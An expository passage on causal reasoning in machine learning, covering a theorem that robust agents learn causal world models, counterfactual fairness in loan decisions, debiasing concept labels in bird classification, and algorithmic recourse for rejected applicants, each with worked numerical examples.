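Some changes do require causal knowledge. In the earlier swelling example, 20% of people have a joint disease, and a model gives anyone without swelling a 5.3% chance of having it. Suppose every patient in a new ward takes a drug that removes swelling. Because the disease causes the swelling, the disease is as common as before and the right answer is 20%, but the model gives 5.3% for everyone. If swelling caused the disease, 5.3% would be right. The original records fit both possibilities, so adapting the model to the new ward requires information from another source about which causes which.

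Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this into a general theorem. Their agent makes a decision to maximize utility, and its regret is how much less utility it obtains than the best policy would. The conditions change through "local interventions", which alter a variable by a rule that depends only on its own value, such as fixing it or flipping it, or through random mixtures of these. If the agent decides optimally under all such changes, the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects its utility can be recovered from its decisions. If its regret is small, an approximate model can be recovered, which may omit weak arrows and has errors that grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

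The theorem assumes that:

- the variables include every common cause, though the agent need not observe them all;
- the decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility;
- no single policy is best under all conditions;
- whoever reconstructs the causal model knows the utility function;
- the environment is not one of the rare, finely tuned cases in which a variable's effects leave the best decision unchanged.

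The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent can bet that a patient's knee is swollen. It gains 1 if it is right, loses 1 if it is wrong, and gets 0 if it doesn't bet. An observer wants to know the chance of swelling when someone makes a patient sick, P(swelling | do(sick)). The true value is 0.8.

1. The observer offers a lottery. With probability q, the patient becomes sick, and otherwise any swelling goes away.
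2. The bet is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average in the first case and −1 in the second. The agent therefore bets only if 0.6q − (1 − q) is positive, which means q above 0.625.
3. The observer doesn't know the 0.6, but by trying different values of q she sees the agent switch at 0.625. She works backwards to (1 − 0.625)/0.625 = 0.6, which gives a probability of 0.8.
4. A similar lottery with do(healthy) gives 0.1. The two probabilities differ, so the disease affects swelling.
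5. A third lottery leaves the disease alone and gives an overall swelling rate of 0.24. Solving 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.24 gives a disease rate, p, of 20%.

The agent never bet on the disease, yet its bets reveal how common the disease is and how it affects knees.

In this theorem, an agent has "learned" a causal model if someone could reconstruct one from its decisions. The agent need not contain a readable graph or a concept labelled "disease". The theorem requires the agent to do well under every local change to every variable, including hidden ones, which is much more demanding than classifying birds against one new set of backgrounds. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to have learned some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

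The theorem also doesn't recommend using only causes as inputs, which is the approach Nastl and Hardt tested. An agent with the right causal model can use swelling as evidence in ordinary wards and ignore it in wards where a drug has removed the swelling. The C²BM can't do this because it leaves out symptoms.

Causal knowledge of the model itself can also help under changed conditions. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses a language model's internal features to predict whether its answers will be correct. On unfamiliar inputs, features that affect the model's output were much better predictors than features that do not. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) reports more accurate classification of images from new settings when features are chosen by their effect on predictions as well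 as their stability. Neither result depends on a causal graph of the world.

### A model that ignores gender

Suppose a lender repeats the employer's simpler test, changing only "woman" to "man" on every application, and no decision changes. The lender then knows, without needing a causal graph, that the model doesn't use the gender entry directly.

Counterfactual fairness, a criterion that Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, concerns whether, for example, a female applicant would have received the same decision if she had been a man, with everything that would have followed from that.

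Suppose the model approves anyone who earns at least $60,000. Everyone's salary is $50,000 plus an individual amount that does not depend on gender, and employers discriminate by paying men an extra $10,000. A woman who earns $55,000 has an individual amount of $5,000, so as a man she would have earned $65,000 and received the loan. The model passes the lender's test but is not counterfactually fair to her.

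Now suppose that employers pay men and women equally, but the lender found most of its male applicants through a firm that pays high salaries. The records could look the same, but this woman would have earned $55,000 as a man too, so the decision is counterfactually fair. The lender can't tell from the model or the records which story is true. Richens and Everitt list counterfactual fairness among the methods that need a causal model of how the data arose.

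The two tests can also conflict. If employers do discriminate, the lender could make its decisions counterfactually fair by adding $10,000 to women's salaries before applying the threshold. Changing "woman" to "man" on the form would then change some decisions, so the model would fail the first test. Choosing between the tests is a moral and legal matter that can't be resolved with a causal graph.

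Dominici and colleagues claim only to remove a concept's influence within the model. Blocking "gender" there does not correct a pay gap already present in the salaries. The CelebA hiring test by De Felice and colleagues does not show an effect beyond the model either, because they wrote the fictional manager's rules themselves, and nobody has such rules for real applicants.

### Removing confounding from concept labels

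Bias can also enter through the concept labels. In one photograph with greenish light, an annotator marked a pelagic cormorant's back as definitely green. The light affected both the image and the label, so it is a confounder. A model trained on such labels can learn to detect "green back" from the light.

Bahadori and Heckerman (2020), in *Debiasing Concept-based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, propose a correction based on a causal graph. The species influences the bird's true concepts, d, while the context, u, distorts both the image and the recorded concepts: c = d + h(u). If the context is unrelated to the species, averaging over all photographs of a species turns the distortion into a constant:

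E[c | species] = E[d | species] + constant.

The species serves as an instrument, because it is related to the concepts but not to the context. The method has three main steps:

1. Replace each concept label with its average for the species.
2. Train a network to predict these averages from the image.
3. Train the final stage to predict the species from the network's predictions.

In simulations, more data did not eliminate the error in an ordinary model's concepts, and the new method came closer to the true concepts. For the cormorant, the new method predicted 0.11 for "green back", close to the species average of 0.12, where the annotator had put 1. The correct species was among the model's five best guesses for 49.3% of birds, up from 39.5%.

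Some of that extra accuracy could come from leakage, because a species' averages for hundreds of concepts are almost enough to identify the species. Averaging also erases real differences between birds of the same species.

The assumption about context is doubtful even for birds, since gulls often appear near water. It would fail completely on the training images where each species has a different background. It would also fail in many fairness cases. For example, if annotators rate men as more "professional" and employers hire more men, gender affects both the labels and the outcome, so averaging by outcome keeps the bias.

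### What a rejected applicant should do

Algorithmic recourse is the search for actions that would change a model's decision about a person. A common approach is to find the smallest change to the inputs that flips the decision and recommend that change. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this can be poor advice, because changing one of a person's circumstances often changes others.

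In one example, a model grants a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 scores $200,000. She would qualify if her balance alone rose by $5,000, or if her salary alone rose by $25,000, which is a third.

But people in this example save 30% of their salary, so a higher salary also raises the balance. Karimi and colleagues work out the result in the three steps of Pearl's method for counterfactuals:

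1. Find what is particular to her. Her balance is $25,000 and 30% of her salary is $22,500, so she has $2,500 from other sources.
2. Raise her salary by $10,000, to $85,000.
3. Recompute the balance as 0.3 × $85,000 + $2,500 = $28,000.

Her new score is $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000, so a rise of 13% is enough. Their measure of effort divides each change by the feature's range. By that measure, finding the extra $5,000 would be about twice as hard for her.

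Ignoring such effects can also lead to advice that fails. Karimi and colleagues describe farmers choosing a site for a rice paddy, where each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by about 1°C. Suppose a model predicts a good harvest when the altitude in hundreds of metres plus the temperature in degrees is at least 30. A site at 300 metres and 25°C scores 28. Moving 200 metres higher would raise the score to 30 if the temperature stayed the same, but it falls to 23°C, so the score is still 28. No higher site would do better, though a greenhouse might, because it would break the link between altitude and temperature.

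Karimi and colleagues prove that changing some features leaves a person with exactly the recommended values only if those features affect no others. They also tested their method on German credit records. For 50 rejected applicants, the usual recommendations required on average 39% more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another. Their method could not have done worse, because it searches a wider set of actions using the same causal equations that determine the results. The size of the difference depends on those equations, which they estimated from the records using an assumed graph.

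*Equality of Effort via Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) applies the same calculation to fairness by comparing the effort that different people need to get a favourable decision. It relies on strong assumptions, including complete causal equations and no hidden common causes.

Small errors in the equations can make the advice wrong. If the loan applicant saves 20% of her salary instead of 30%, a $10,000 rise brings her score to only $220,000, and she needs a rise of $12,500. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) develops a probabilistic approach for cases where nobody knows the true equations. A cautious adviser could recommend the larger rise, which works for any savings rate of 20% or more.

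Recourse also aims only to change the model's decision. That may be enough for a loan applicant. But if a model predicts a disease from swelling, a patient who takes a drug for her swelling lowers the model's output and is no less likely to have the disease.

Koh and colleagues accept this limit, and a correct graph like the one De Felice and colleagues aim for would prevent advice to treat symptoms. But advice often requires more than the graph. The loan applicant can infer from an arrow from salary to savings that a raise will increase her savings, but she needs the savings rate to know how large a raise to ask for.
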